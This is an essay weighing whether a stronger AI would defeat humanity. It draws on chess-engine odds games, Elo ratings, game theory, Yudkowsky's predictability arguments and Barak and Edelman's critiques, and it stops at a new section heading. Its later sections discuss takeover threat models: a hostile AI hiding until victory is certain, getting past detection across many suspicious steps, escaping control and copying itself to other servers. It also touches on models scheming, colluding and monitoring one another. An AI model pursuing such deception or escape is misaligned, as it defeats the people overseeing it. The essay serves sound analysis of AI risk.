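# Why a capable AI may pursue a goal differently from humans, and what that means for predicting who wins

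## Goals, strength and methods in an artificial agent

An artificial agent is a computer system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as winning a game or repairing software. Two agents with the same goal and similar ability can pursue it differently because they learned from different data, against different opponents and from different starting conditions. This interests writers on AI risk, who ask who would win a conflict between people and a very capable AI, and how anyone could predict the outcome. Much of the evidence comes from board games, where the rules fix the goal, the players leave a full record of their moves, and engineers know how they trained each program.

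The chess engine Stockfish, a program that plays chess, is far stronger than any human. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal describes playing Stockfish 14 after removing the engine's queen. Chess players call such a handicap "odds" and have long used it to even up games between unequal players. The blogger is an amateur rated about 1100 on the Elo scale, the standard measure of chess strength. The post gives a rating of 2853 for Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, and an estimated 3549 for Stockfish 14. On equal terms, titotal's estimated chance of winning a game was one in 1.3 million, but titotal won about nine games in ten when the engine played without its queen.

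Stockfish won pieces by tactics in those games, but it calculates from the board without considering its opponent, so it never chose a position because an amateur would find it confusing. A grandmaster might well have done so. After a harder series, in which the engine was missing only a rook, titotal suggested that a grandmaster, though a weaker player than Stockfish, could outperform it at those odds because a grandmaster can "think psychologically" and pick traps that a particular opponent would struggle with.

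Distinguishing between goal, strength and method resolves the puzzle. Stockfish and a grandmaster playing the same side have the same goal, to win. Strength is how well an agent does against particular opponents from particular starting conditions, and in ordinary chess Stockfish is much stronger. Method is how an agent habitually approaches the task. A grandmaster who is a queen down avoids exchanges and seeks complications, while Stockfish looks for the move that holds up best against the best replies. We can't tell from titotal's games alone whether Stockfish lost because of the missing queen or because of its method, since a grandmaster might have lost most of them too.

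### Where methods come from

An artificial agent can get its methods by copying people, practising against itself, or calculating during the game, and many systems combine these. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program for the board game Go, is a useful example because its makers also trained a version that copied people, for comparison.

Imitation learning trains a system to predict or copy what human experts did. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a neural network on human games to match the expert's move as often as possible, and its preferred move eventually matched in 60.4% of test positions. This kind of training fully rewards a network for reproducing an expert's mistake and penalizes it for preferring a better move that the expert overlooked.

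Self-play drops the human examples. The system plays against copies of itself, at first at random, and the only reward is the result. For AlphaGo Zero the quantity that training made as small as possible was, leaving out a term that keeps the network's parameters small,

(z − v)² − π · log p

Here v is the network's forecast of the result and z is the actual result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so the first term penalises bad forecasts. In the second term, p stands for the probabilities the network gives to the possible moves before looking ahead, and π for the probabilities the program reaches after looking ahead. This term trains the network to bring p closer to π. The copying version used the same formula, but with a low weight on the first term and with π set to 1 for the move the human expert had played. The two versions differed mainly in where the games came from and what counted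 as a good move.

Self-play rewards a system for beating a copy of itself. The copy soon stops making beginners' mistakes, so the system gets little practice in provoking them. Ordinary self-play in chess also doesn't begin with a queen missing. The developers of the engine Leela Chess Zero found that their regular networks played badly with several pieces gone, so they trained a separate network for odds games, according to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024).

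Search means looking ahead during play through possible moves and replies before choosing one. It can affect playing strength more than anything in the network. Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 Elo with search, and the same network at 3,055 when it played its first choice without search.

The classical form of search in chess is minimax. As *Minibal* (2026) describes it, the program builds a tree of possible continuations to some depth, scores the positions at the ends of the branches, and passes the scores back to the current position. Each earlier position takes the highest score among its successors if the program is to move and the lowest if the opponent is to move, on the assumption that the opponent always finds the best reply.

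Suppose a losing engine has two possible moves, with scores counted in pawns. The quiet move leaves it 9 pawns behind whatever happens. The trap leaves it 12 behind if the opponent finds the right answer and 3 ahead if the opponent plays the natural but wrong one. Minimax assumes the best reply from any opponent, so it scores the trap at −12 and plays the quiet move. On average, though, the trap does better if the opponent goes wrong more than one time in five, and an amateur may go wrong far more often than that.

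Designers of almost all chess engines deliberately model an opponent who never errs, as far as the engine can judge, because counting on mistakes is risky, as *Giraffe* (2015), a work on machine learning in chess, explains. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), this assumption is appropriate with perfect knowledge of the game. But real engines work with approximate scores, so it can be reasonable to model an opponent who plays in a different style and to target that opponent's weaknesses.

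Even a program with such a model may be unable to use all of it. In *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025) point out that search usually looks only a limited number of steps ahead and fills in the rest by assuming that both sides play rationally from then on. In their contrived example, an opponent always resigns a certain number of moves after hearing "please let me win". A program whose search stops one move before the resignation will never find that the phrase works.

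Human experts also learn their methods from particular sources, such as teachers, rules of thumb and the people they usually play. Silver and colleagues describe human knowledge of Go as the product of millions of games over thousands of years, condensed into patterns, proverbs and books. titotal beat Stockfish by following a rule that chess teachers give beginners, which is to play safely and exchange pieces when ahead. Human methods can fit a situation badly too. In one handicap that Leela Chess Zero offered, the engine gave up its queen and the human a knight, and the developers noted that players well versed in opening theory faced unfamiliar openings.

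### What a rating measures

People usually express strength in chess as an Elo rating, a number from which one can calculate the expected score between two players. A win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. If D is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

The handbook of FIDE, the international chess federation, has given this formula as a close approximation to its official tables. For a player 200 points ahead, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.32, so the expected score is 1/1.32, or about 76%. For a player 400 points ahead, it is 1/1.1, or about 91%. The same formula gives titotal's figure of one in 1.3 million for a player 2,449 points behind.

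The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding a thousand points to everyone's rating would change no prediction. The FIDE regulations (2023) accordingly describe the scale as arbitrary. A rating summarizes results against a particular field of opponents, and it depends on both that field and the rules of the calculation.

In 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, then second in the world, gained nine rating points in two months, which reflected a FIDE rule more than any improvement in his chess. He won all eleven of his games in weak tournaments where the strongest opponent was rated 2250, according to ChessBase's *FIDE changes rating regulations* (2025). The rule treated any opponent of a top player as at most 400 points weaker. The official tables give an expected score of 92% at that difference, so each win exceeded expectation by 0.08. A grandmaster's rating changes by ten times that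 surplus, so each win added 0.8 points. FIDE dropped the rule for the highest-rated players that October. A player rated 2650 now gains nothing by beating one rated 1900, according to ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*.

Stockfish's rating of 3549 needs the same care. People lose practically every game against an engine this strong, so their results can hardly support such a high number. Ratings like this are based on games between engines, started from level positions. The formula doesn't account for a missing queen or an opponent's habits. Using the rating to forecast a game at odds against an amateur therefore applies it to opponents and starting conditions that weren't used to calculate it.

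### Equilibrium play and exploitative play

Deciding whether to set a trap is one case of a more general choice, which rock-paper-scissors illustrates simply. If a win scores +1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, a player who picks each option at random with equal probability will average 0 against any opponent. This is the game's equilibrium strategy. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in their paper on the poker program Pluribus, define a Nash equilibrium as a list of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Equilibrium play therefore means choosing moves that even the best possible replies can't exploit.

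If the opponent throws Rock every time, the random player still averages 0, but a player who always throws Paper wins every round. Exploitative play means choosing the moves that do best against the mistakes a particular opponent is likely to make. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, a post on the chess site Lichess, uses the same game to explain that players must become exploitable themselves to exploit others. An opponent who notices that the player always throws Paper will switch to Scissors.

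Game theorists measure both sides of this trade-off. A strategy's gain is how much more it earns against a given opponent than equilibrium play guarantees. Its exploitability is how far below that guarantee its earnings could fall against an opponent who knows the strategy. If an opponent in rock-paper-scissors throws Rock half the time and Paper and Scissors a quarter of the time each, always throwing Paper gains 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 a round and has an exploitability of 1. A player who throws Paper on a fraction q of rounds and picks at random on the rest gains q/4, with an exploitability of q.

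In richer games, the trade-off between exploiting an opponent and being exploitable can be much better. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) computed compromise strategies for Leduc hold'em, a miniature form of poker, that prepare for both a flawed opponent and a perfect one. Against one opponent with many small faults, such a strategy captured 46% of the greatest possible gain at 6% of the exploitability. An agent with some model of its opponent therefore doesn't have to choose between exploiting it fully and playing entirely safe.

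The appeal of equilibrium play lies in a guarantee. It holds for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, which theorists call zero-sum. Every such game with finitely many possible moves has a value, written v: the best average result that a player can secure against an opponent who replies as well as possible. An equilibrium strategy earns at least v against anyone. *Student of Games* (2021) describes this as perfect defence. (With more than two players the guarantee no longer holds.)

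In rock-paper-scissors, the game's value v is 0, so the equilibrium player cannot lose on average. Brown and Sandholm say equilibrium play is unbeatable provided that the rules give neither side an advantage, or that the players take turns having it. The approach has worked very well where this condition holds. By their account, every AI that had reached superhuman level in checkers, chess, Go and two-player poker was developed by trying to approximate an equilibrium, and none by trying to detect and exploit an opponent's weaknesses.

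A player who starts a queen down does not meet the condition. If a win scores 1, a draw one half and a loss 0, the value of the game without the queen is, as far as anyone can tell, v = 0. The player is then guaranteed only a result of at least 0, which resigning before the first move would also secure. The guarantee doesn't help the player choose a move either, because every move loses against perfect replies. In practice an engine still ranks its moves by approximate scores, but those scores estimate how each position would fare against strong play, which would win against any of the moves.

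The usual objection to exploitative play also doesn't apply in a lost position. Exploitability measures how far a strategy's score can fall below v, and here v is already 0, the lowest possible score. The player therefore risks nothing by playing for the opponent's mistakes, which are the only way to win. How often they occur depends on the opponent, and a careful enough opponent will make none that change the result.

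People who try to predict a contest between humanity and a very capable AI disagree about what would decide it. Some expect the stronger mind to win. Robert Miles, whom titotal cites, compares humanity to an amateur who cannot expect to beat a chess grandmaster, whatever the details of the game. titotal replies that a large enough advantage in resources will defeat any advantage in intelligence, as when Stockfish lost to an opponent with an extra queen. Others hold that predicting the winner also requires knowing what methods the AI learned in training, and whether they suit the opponent and starting position it actually meets.

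## The view that strength predicts the winner but not the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group on AI risk, has made the best-known case for expecting the stronger mind to win. In *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, he asks what weak chess players believe when they think Garry Kasparov is better than some lesser grandmaster. Their belief is about the result. The more highly they think of Kasparov, the more probability they put on final positions in which he has won. The belief can't be about moves, because weak players can only guess either man's next move by looking for the best move they can find themselves, so they make the same guess for both.

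The essay's other example is a drive to the airport through an unfamiliar city, with a local friend at the wheel. The passenger can't predict any of the turns but can predict that the car will reach the airport, even without knowing where the trip began.

According to *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work to which Yudkowsky contributed, people who consider a sufficiently intelligent program become less confident that they can predict its exact actions and more confident of the final outcome. This state of mind is named after Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who never managed to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell replied that nobody else could write it either.

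### Why a weaker player can't predict every move

The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in a match in 1997. A weaker player can't predict Deep Blue's exact move in every position, because anyone who could would play as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states the general rule that, in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Deep Blue's programmers gave up the ability to foresee its moves when they built a program that played better than they did, but they still knew it would try to win.

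*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents the same reasoning as a proof by contradiction about superintelligence, a system smarter than any person. The proof rules out only predictions that are both precise and consistent, and Yampolskiy accepts that an observer may still do better than chance. For example, an amateur can often predict a chess engine's move when that move is to recapture a queen.

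This limit matters because an opponent can benefit from foreseeing only some moves. Even under Vinge's principle, a strong player may reliably make one kind of mistake, and a weaker player who knows about it can prepare for it without being able to predict the strong player's other moves.

A reader of Arbital's entry also pointed out that a person with pen, paper and enough time could carry out all of Deep Blue's calculations by hand and predict its moves exactly. The entry makes an exception only for prediction with the aid of a machine, which doesn't cover calculation by hand. But this objection doesn't refute the first step of the argument, since someone who did the calculations could play as well as Deep Blue, though one game might take many lifetimes. The principle is best read as a claim about what people can foresee with their own abilities in the time they have.

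### Why the winner is easier to predict

The companion website to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* brings the example up to date. On the page *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, they write that they couldn't predict Stockfish 17's moves in a match but could easily predict the winner. They expect the same of AI systems that act in the real world. As a system gets smarter, it becomes harder to predict what it will do but easier to predict that it will reach its goal. They call this "steering". In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, they describe Stockfish as steering the board towards checkmate whatever its human opponent tries, short of turning it off.

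The difference between the two kinds of forecast can be very large. Suppose someone guesses each of Stockfish's moves correctly half the time, and the guesses are independent. The chance of foreseeing all the engine's moves in a 40-move game is then 0.5^40, or about one in a trillion. Forecasting the result takes only two ratings. The post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* puts Stockfish at 3700 and Magnus Carlsen, at the highest rating any human has reached, at 2882. With a difference of 818 points, the Elo formula gives Stockfish an expected score of

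1 / (1 + 10^(−818/400)) ≈ 0.99

So Carlsen could expect to score about one point in a hundred games, almost certainly from two draws, according to the post. The exact figure is doubtful because engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines, but few people would expect Carlsen to win.

The first number is not the reason for the second. The moves of a game between two equally matched grandmasters are also nearly impossible to predict, and the winner is hard to predict too. A prediction of 40 exact moves is right for only one sequence, whereas a prediction that Stockfish wins is right for an enormous number of different games. Confidence in the winner comes from knowing Stockfish's goal and how much better it is than its opponent at achieving it.

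An observer can be unable to predict a player's moves and still be confident that the player will lose. A reader of Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) pointed out that someone who picks moves at random is also hard to predict, and that each surprising move makes an opponent more confident of beating them. Arbital distinguishes this kind of player from a strong one with a thought experiment. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, an observer writes down a probability for every legal move. An imaginary player called RandomBlue then picks its move at random according to those probabilities. On any single turn, the observer assigns the same probabilities to both players' moves, but should expect Deep Blue to do far better over the whole game.

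Deep Blue plays the move it rates highest. If it plays a move the observer gave a 2% probability, it must have rated that move above the observer's favourite, so the observer should suspect that the move is better than it looks. If RandomBlue plays the same move, it has just picked at random a move that the observer had reason to think was poor.

The effect builds up over a game. Suppose that on each turn the observer unknowingly assigns a total probability of 5% to serious blunders. Deep Blue detects these blunders and never plays them. RandomBlue will play at least one in 40 turns with probability 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87%.

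Identical forecasts of each move in a chess game can go with different forecasts of its outcome, even though the rules fix what follows from any sequence of moves. If Anyone Builds It explains that this happens because no observer can work out all those consequences. A surprising move by a stronger player is therefore evidence about consequences that the observer missed.

### Routes that nobody has imagined

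On this view, a stronger agent may also win by a route that no human expert had listed. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds. In the strong form, the agent knows facts that people don't, and uses them in strategies that people wouldn't recognize as successful even if they saw them in advance. Yudkowsky's example is someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. They could understand a plan to run cold river water over nearby surfaces, but if they saw a sketch of an air conditioner, they wouldn't know enough physics to see why it would work.

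If this view is right, failing to think of a way for an AI to win is weak evidence that there is none. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a winning route exists, and experts then search for one and find nothing. If the experts would miss a real route 90% of the time, the probability that one exists falls only to about 47%. If they would miss it only 1% of the time, as might be true in a very simple game, the probability falls to about 1%.

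Yudkowsky's story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025) makes fun of people who ignore that a player's strength can predict the winner without predicting the moves. Its main character, an amateur called Mr. Humman, loses to a visiting International Master. He can't think of any chess insight the Master might have that he lacks, and concludes that the Master is merely faster.

But the calculation gives no reason to believe that a route exists. The experts' failure lowered the probability slightly, and the initial 50% had to come from outside the calculation. People who know a domain can also rule out routes without listing them. Yampolskiy quotes an example: even an arbitrarily smart agent shouldn't be able to turn lead into gold by ordinary chemistry. Yudkowsky, too, accepts that a novice who can't imagine what a chess program will do on the board still knows that it won't knock the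 board over.

An unfamiliar method does not show that an agent is strong. Yudkowsky notes that an AI may be less competent than people overall and still be hard to predict, because it searches among possibilities that people find difficult to handle. An observer needs separate evidence of strength, such as a record of results, before treating a strange move as a good one.

### What has to be true for the stronger agent to win

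According to Yudkowsky's essay, the passenger in the airport example relies on knowing that the friend who is driving wants the passenger to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city. The essay takes for granted that the driver can reach the airport in time, which even the best driver couldn't do if the flight left in five minutes. A forecast about a contest depends on similar conditions.

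Strength predicts an outcome only if the agent is steering towards it. Programmers give a chess engine the goal of winning, but If Anyone Builds It stresses that skill does not in general determine an agent's goal, since two equally able generals may fight for opposite sides. An observer who knows that an AI is strong can therefore infer that it is likely to get what it is aiming for, but not what that is. To predict that an AI would defeat humanity, one also has to argue that it would want something that people would try to prevent.

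The agent's strength must also hold in the setting where the contest takes place. In *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, the character Tessa defends Elo ratings against Mr. Humman, who insists that every good player is better at some things and worse at others. Tessa grants that real skill is complicated, and that if two players' likely moves were compared in every possible position, the weaker player's would sometimes be better. But she argues that if the stronger player chooses better in 90% of positions, a single number will predict the results well.

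Tessa adds that this comparison weighs the positions that probably arise when the two play. So if a contest begins among the other 10% of positions, or one side can steer it there, the usual rating may predict the winner poorly.

Stockfish has a weakness of this kind. The post on whether it is a chess superintelligence gives an example of a "fortress", a defensive position that the attacker can't break into even with extra pieces. Human players can see at a glance that the example is a draw. Stockfish evaluates it as clearly winning for the side with more pieces, and corrects this only when its search reaches the point where the rules end the game after fifty moves without progress. A commenter on the post explained that the weakness has lasted because fortresses are rare. Developers accept changes to Stockfish only after testing them in games between versions of the engine, and detecting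 fortresses has not added enough strength in those tests to justify the extra complexity.

The post concludes that an AI wouldn't need to be better than people at everything to defeat them, since Stockfish beats every human despite this blind spot. That is a sound reply to anyone who thinks a single weakness in the stronger side is enough to save the weaker one. It works in chess because human players can seldom force a fortress from the normal starting position. Elsewhere, the outcome would depend on how easily people could create the situations that an AI handles badly.

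Even perfect play may not determine how well a player does against people. A commenter on Yudkowsky's story imagines two chess programs that never make a move that worsens the result they could get against perfect replies. One picks moves that people tend to answer wrongly. The other offers a draw whenever the position is theoretically drawn and, if the opponent refuses, heads for positions with few chances to go wrong. If chess is a draw with best play, as the example assumes, the first program would beat people every time and the second would only draw with them.

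The starting position must also be winnable, at least against the opponent in question. A perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw with someone who knows the basic strategy. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, gives pinball as an example of a task too difficult for any intelligent being to do well. Advocates of the view recognize that material matters too. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that Carlsen could give most people a rook and still win, and that the wider the gap in ability, the more pieces he would have to give up to make the game even. The games titotal played against a Stockfish without its queen begin to test how large a handicap a given gap can overcome.

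### Whether a general agent would adapt

Yudkowsky answers doubts about unfamiliar settings by arguing that a sufficiently general agent would adapt to them. His argument uses the idea of efficiency. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as efficient relative to a group of people if it never makes a real error that they can systematically predict in advance. A superintelligence might not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but people shouldn't expect to know that its estimate will be 10% too high, because it could follow the same reasoning they used and correct the estimate itself.

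The same reasoning applies to strategy. An efficient agent must be able to consider any useful strategy people can think of, and to learn a model of the world at least as accurate as theirs. If a grandmaster can see that a player who is a queen down should set traps for a nervous amateur, such an agent can see it too. It would not keep choosing quiet moves just because they had worked in training.

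This closes the gap that Vinge's principle leaves open, but it assumes much more than superior strength. If Anyone Builds It says that a player who is only moderately better than you will usually win but still make blunders that you correctly recognize. Efficiency requires a player so much better than you that when one of its moves looks bad, you doubt your own analysis. Arbital acknowledges that no such agent was known outside very limited domains when its entry was written. Chess programs were already far stronger than any human, but an expert with hours to think might still find a better move than the program's.

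A reader of the entry tried to show that any superintelligence would be efficient at every task. The reader assumed that a superintelligence would correct any bias it knew about, and that it would by definition be better than people at predicting its own remaining errors. People could then never foresee an error it had failed to correct. The conclusion follows, but the second assumption already contains nearly all of it. An AI that is much stronger than people at most tasks, but worse at noticing one kind of mistake in its own play, would not meet the definition and could still be a formidable opponent.

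In a comment on the same page, a defender of the idea calls efficiency "an extremely plausible thing to expect given enough raw cognitive power". The example of Stockfish can't support that expectation. It shows that we can confidently predict a very strong player will win without being able to predict its moves, but Stockfish does not detect its own trouble with fortresses or change how it plays, so its developers would have to do both.

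## The view that enough resources beat greater intelligence

Robert Miles, who has posted YouTube videos on AI safety for over a decade (Shapira, *Rob Miles Top AI Safety Communicator*), likens humanity to a chess amateur facing a grandmaster. According to titotal, Miles argues that going into the details of such a fight is pointless because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent".

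titotal replied in 2023 that one of those details is how many pieces each side has. An amateur can expect to beat a far superior opponent who starts with few enough of them, and titotal played Stockfish at several handicaps to find out how few.

### How much material an amateur needed

With ratings of about 1100 and 3549, titotal's expected score against Stockfish on equal terms was

1 / (1 + 10^(2449/400)) ≈ 1 / (1 + 10^6.12) ≈ 1 in 1.3 million

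titotal suspects that the true chance of winning was lower still, about that of stumbling on a bug in Stockfish's code. The figure of 1100 is also rough. It came from an online calculator that converts Lichess ratings, and titotal had 1200 there in very fast games and 1600 in somewhat slower ones.

For each handicap, titotal removed pieces in the Lichess board editor and played against the site's strongest computer setting, which gave Stockfish one second of calculation. At queen odds, titotal also won easily against a setting with a deeper and longer search. Chess players usually count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, so a full set is worth 39.

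| Missing from Stockfish's side | Points, titotal to Stockfish | Games | titotal's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 39 to 30 | 10 | about 90% |
| Two bishops | 39 to 33 | 4 described | about 50% |
| Rook | 39 to 34 | about 50 | about 2% |
| Knight | 39 to 36 | a few | 0% |

The middle rows rest on very little data. A player whose true win rate was anywhere between 20% and 80% could easily win two games out of four, and the 2% at rook odds comes from a single win, after which titotal stopped. But the difference between queen odds and rook odds is far too large to be luck.

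titotal played safe by leaving nothing unprotected, checking for forks (attacks by one piece on two others at once) and avoiding clever tactics. Exchanging pieces made the extra queen count for more. At the start, titotal had 30% more material than Stockfish. Once each side had lost its knights and bishops, worth 12 points, titotal would lead 27 points to 18, a 50% advantage. Stockfish also needed its own pieces to trap titotal's, so every exchange left it with fewer ways to recover.

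The same method worked badly at rook odds because a rook starts in the corner and usually does little until the board has cleared. titotal was in effect playing the opening with equal material, and by the time the extra rook came into play, Stockfish had usually won back most of the lead. In one game titotal was still 3 points ahead and moved the rook to avoid a fork, but only one rook move would have kept the advantage, and the one titotal chose led to a different fork.

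Two bishops are worth just one point more than a rook, yet titotal did much better with the bishops. Counting resources predicted the results poorly because it ignored how soon the player could use each piece.

### Why a handicap is worth more to a better player

titotal lost every game at knight odds but found a report of a grandmaster who won 80% of such games against Komodo, another strong engine. This was probably the match in an article that the *‘AI chess’ directory* on the site gwern.net lists under the title "Smerdon Beats Komodo 5-1 With Knight Odds".

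The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimates that a knight handicap is worth more rating points when the player receiving it is stronger. When Kaufman was rated about 2400, he broke even with students rated around 1800 if he started without a knight, which makes the knight worth about 600 points. A player rated 1400 could probably give a knight to one rated 1100, a difference of only 300 points. The knight might be worth 50 points to an average eight-year-old and about 1,000 to an International Master. Kaufman attributes this to weaker players being more likely to blunder away a piece or more, which cancels the handicap. This is why titotal's father, a tournament player, could give his child a queen and often win.

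Kaufman's figures suggest that titotal should have done much worse at queen odds. A 90% score corresponds to a rating lead of 400 × log10(0.9/0.1), or about 382 points, so titotal, an amateur rated 1100, performed like a player rated about 3930. That makes the queen worth about 2,800 points. If a knight is worth 300 points at that level and a queen three times as much, the queen should have been worth closer to 900.

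Handicaps may not simply add up, and titotal warns that Elo estimates are crude for very large gaps. Beyond a certain strength, further rating points may add little to a player's ability to exploit an amateur's mistakes. Stockfish may also have played badly with the handicap, since its developers never trained it for games at odds. A later reviewer of the forum version of titotal's post considered the main result "severely undermined" because an engine built for queen odds plays such games far better.

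### titotal's conclusion

titotal concludes that for any level of intelligence there is some imbalance of resources too large to overcome. Miles's reasoning would make it "obvious" that Stockfish beats an amateur at queen odds, and it didn't. titotal adds that a less intelligent AI under human control might, with people's help, defeat a much more intelligent one that had escaped it.

As titotal acknowledges, the games show very little about what would count as a queen in a real conflict. Having 30% more people would certainly not be enough, since generals have won battles while vastly outnumbered. But the real imbalance could be far greater. If people discovered a hostile AI early, it might face all the world's armed forces while still depending on humans for electricity and servers.

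One commenter on the forum version thought it was too obvious to need an experiment: someone with more options can beat someone smarter. Yudkowsky and Soares would accept this, since they grant that a large enough handicap cancels a gap in chess ability. The dispute is over how large a disadvantage in resources greater intelligence can overcome, and how far ahead people would be when a conflict began.

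The amount of extra resources needed to offset greater skill varies between games. Another commenter pointed out that strategy game designers often give the computer player vast extra resources at the higher difficulty levels, yet human players reliably beat it with better methods.

### Long-range planning in a noisy world

titotal takes it for granted that greater intelligence is a large advantage and asks what can offset it. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman doubt that the advantage would be large where it matters most. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), distinguish short-term goals from long-term ones. Designing a bridge is short-term in their sense, because engineers can judge the design on its merits before anyone builds it. Winning a chess game is short-term too. A company's strategy for the next decade is long-term, because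 nobody can assess it with confidence until the company has carried it out. Taking over the world would require planning of this second kind.

They accept for the sake of argument that AI systems with long-term goals will exist. But people will have AI tools too, so the relevant contest is between such a system and humans assisted by short-term AI. They picture two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. They think the first firm would have little or no advantage, because better information processing helps less the further ahead a firm plans.

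Weather forecasting is their main example. Complex models beat simple ones by a wide margin over a few days, but the margin shrinks as the forecast lengthens. To see why, suppose an error ε in measuring the present doubles every day, and a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches L. The forecast then stays useful for log2(L/ε) days. Measuring the present a thousand times more precisely extends it by only log2(1000), or about ten days.

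They argue that training a system for long-range goals is also difficult. If each step of a plan has a 5% chance of reaching a dead end, only about 0.6% (0.95^100) of hundred-step attempts succeed and give the system something to learn from. A company can't return to an earlier position and try again as a chess program can.

Barak and Edelman also cite Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees averaged 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, while doctors averaged 1.2 and earned a third as much. They say that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean.

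This inference is weak, as a commenter argued under the essay's forum copy, *AI will change the world but won't take it over*. If leadership also depends on other traits, choosing leaders partly for those traits lowers their average intelligence, however useful intelligence is. Suppose success depended equally on twelve unrelated traits. People three standard deviations above average overall would then average only 3/√12, or about 0.87, standard deviations above the mean on each trait. That is almost exactly the chief executives' score, even though more of any trait would always help.

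Another commenter, Vanessa Kosoy, objected that the argument from chaos applies to systems that stay within bounds, like the weather, but that wealth and technology keep growing. Barak replied that simple rules best capture the predictable part of such growth, that people can use these rules as well as an AI can, and that the rest is noise. This answers the point about forecasting, but a planner doesn't need a long forecast to gather money, computing power and allies, which are useful in almost any future.

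An AI might not need long plans. A third commenter expected it to choose short, simple ones that suited its strengths, such as breaking into computer networks. Barak considers hacking suited to short-term AI because the task is well specified and people can check the results. Defenders could use the same tools, and the essay suggests that they might greatly extend the use of software whose security has been mathematically proven.

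The history of chess is a reason for caution about relying on tools. Barak and Edelman note that teams of a human and an engine consistently beat engines alone in the 1990s and 2000s. They know of no major tournament of this kind since DeepMind's AlphaZero and the jump in engine strength that followed, presumably because the human no longer added anything to the team. This fits their argument, since they class chess as short-term, but it means that people would have to contribute by setting long-range strategy.

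### From planning to relative power

Neither writer appears to have withdrawn the essay, which they described at the time as closer to Barak's views than to Edelman's. But in Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Barak argued on a different basis that humanity could survive a hostile superintelligence, although he expected AI to become superhuman in a growing number of respects within a few years.

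Barak argues that the damage an agent can do depends on its power relative to others. North Korea's present arsenal might have let it rule the world 200 years ago, but today the country is poor and isolated. Barak concedes that a single superintelligence bent on destroying humanity would succeed if no other superintelligence opposed it. Where many actors have such systems, he uses computing power as a rough measure of intelligence and compares how much goes to attack with how much goes to defence.

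Suppose defenders have 100 times the attackers' resources. If AI multiplies the effectiveness of both sides equally, the ratio stays at 100 to 1. If it helps attackers ten times as much, the ratio falls to 10 to 1, which may or may not be safe. Barak expects any such advantage for attackers to be limited, and he thinks very large attacks are disproportionately hard.

This brings him close to titotal's position, except that he counts AI systems among the resources. His argument works only if those systems keep working for people. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, March 2026), Barak reported no very significant scheming or collusion among models, which meant developers could use some models to monitor others. He called this perhaps the most important good news on AI safety so far, but warned that it needed continued checking.

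Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data center could have abilities that leave humans very little chance of competing with it (summarized in Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). If he is right, an AI's difficulty practising in the real world would protect people much less than Barak and Edelman supposed.

### Secrecy, persuasion, technology and time

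Chess has no hidden pieces, no negotiation and no inventions, and the players take turns. titotal agrees that secret information, new technology and betrayal would favour the more intelligent side in a real conflict, but each can also work against that side.

titotal's favourable case depends on people discovering a hostile AI early. A commenter replied that detecting deceit is itself a battle of intelligence, and that such an AI would hide until it was sure to win. But hiding is demanding. Barak's 2025 post points out that an attacker who wants a forbidden answer from an AI system needs to get past its refusals only once, while one who must avoid detection has to do so every time. If each of 100 suspicious steps carried an independent 3% risk of discovery, the chance of completing them all unseen would be 0.97^100, or about 5%. A clever attacker would of course look for a plan with fewer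 such steps.

Barak and Edelman doubt that intelligence helps much with persuasion, and give the example of trying to talk a dog out of its bone. A reader answered that people are much better at this than another dog would be, because they can distract the dog or offer it something it wants more. Persuasion also depends on trust. Another reader thought that humans with AI advisers would find allies more easily than an AI acting alone, because the humans would seem less dangerous.

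New technology favours whoever develops it first. Barak expects defenders to do so as long as AI systems that serve people outnumber hostile ones, and he thinks this would leave time to prepare. But early warning helps only if people act on it, and as of March 2026 he saw no sign that governments were preparing.

Thinking speed matters little when players take turns, but a commenter on titotal's post expected an AI to think so fast that people would seem like plants to it. titotal's counterexample is a missile flying at 800 km/h towards the AI's servers. If launched from 400 km away, it would arrive in half an hour. That might be plenty of time for an AI that could copy itself elsewhere over a network, but not for one that first had to build other servers to run on.

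## The view that training decides what an agent's strength is worth

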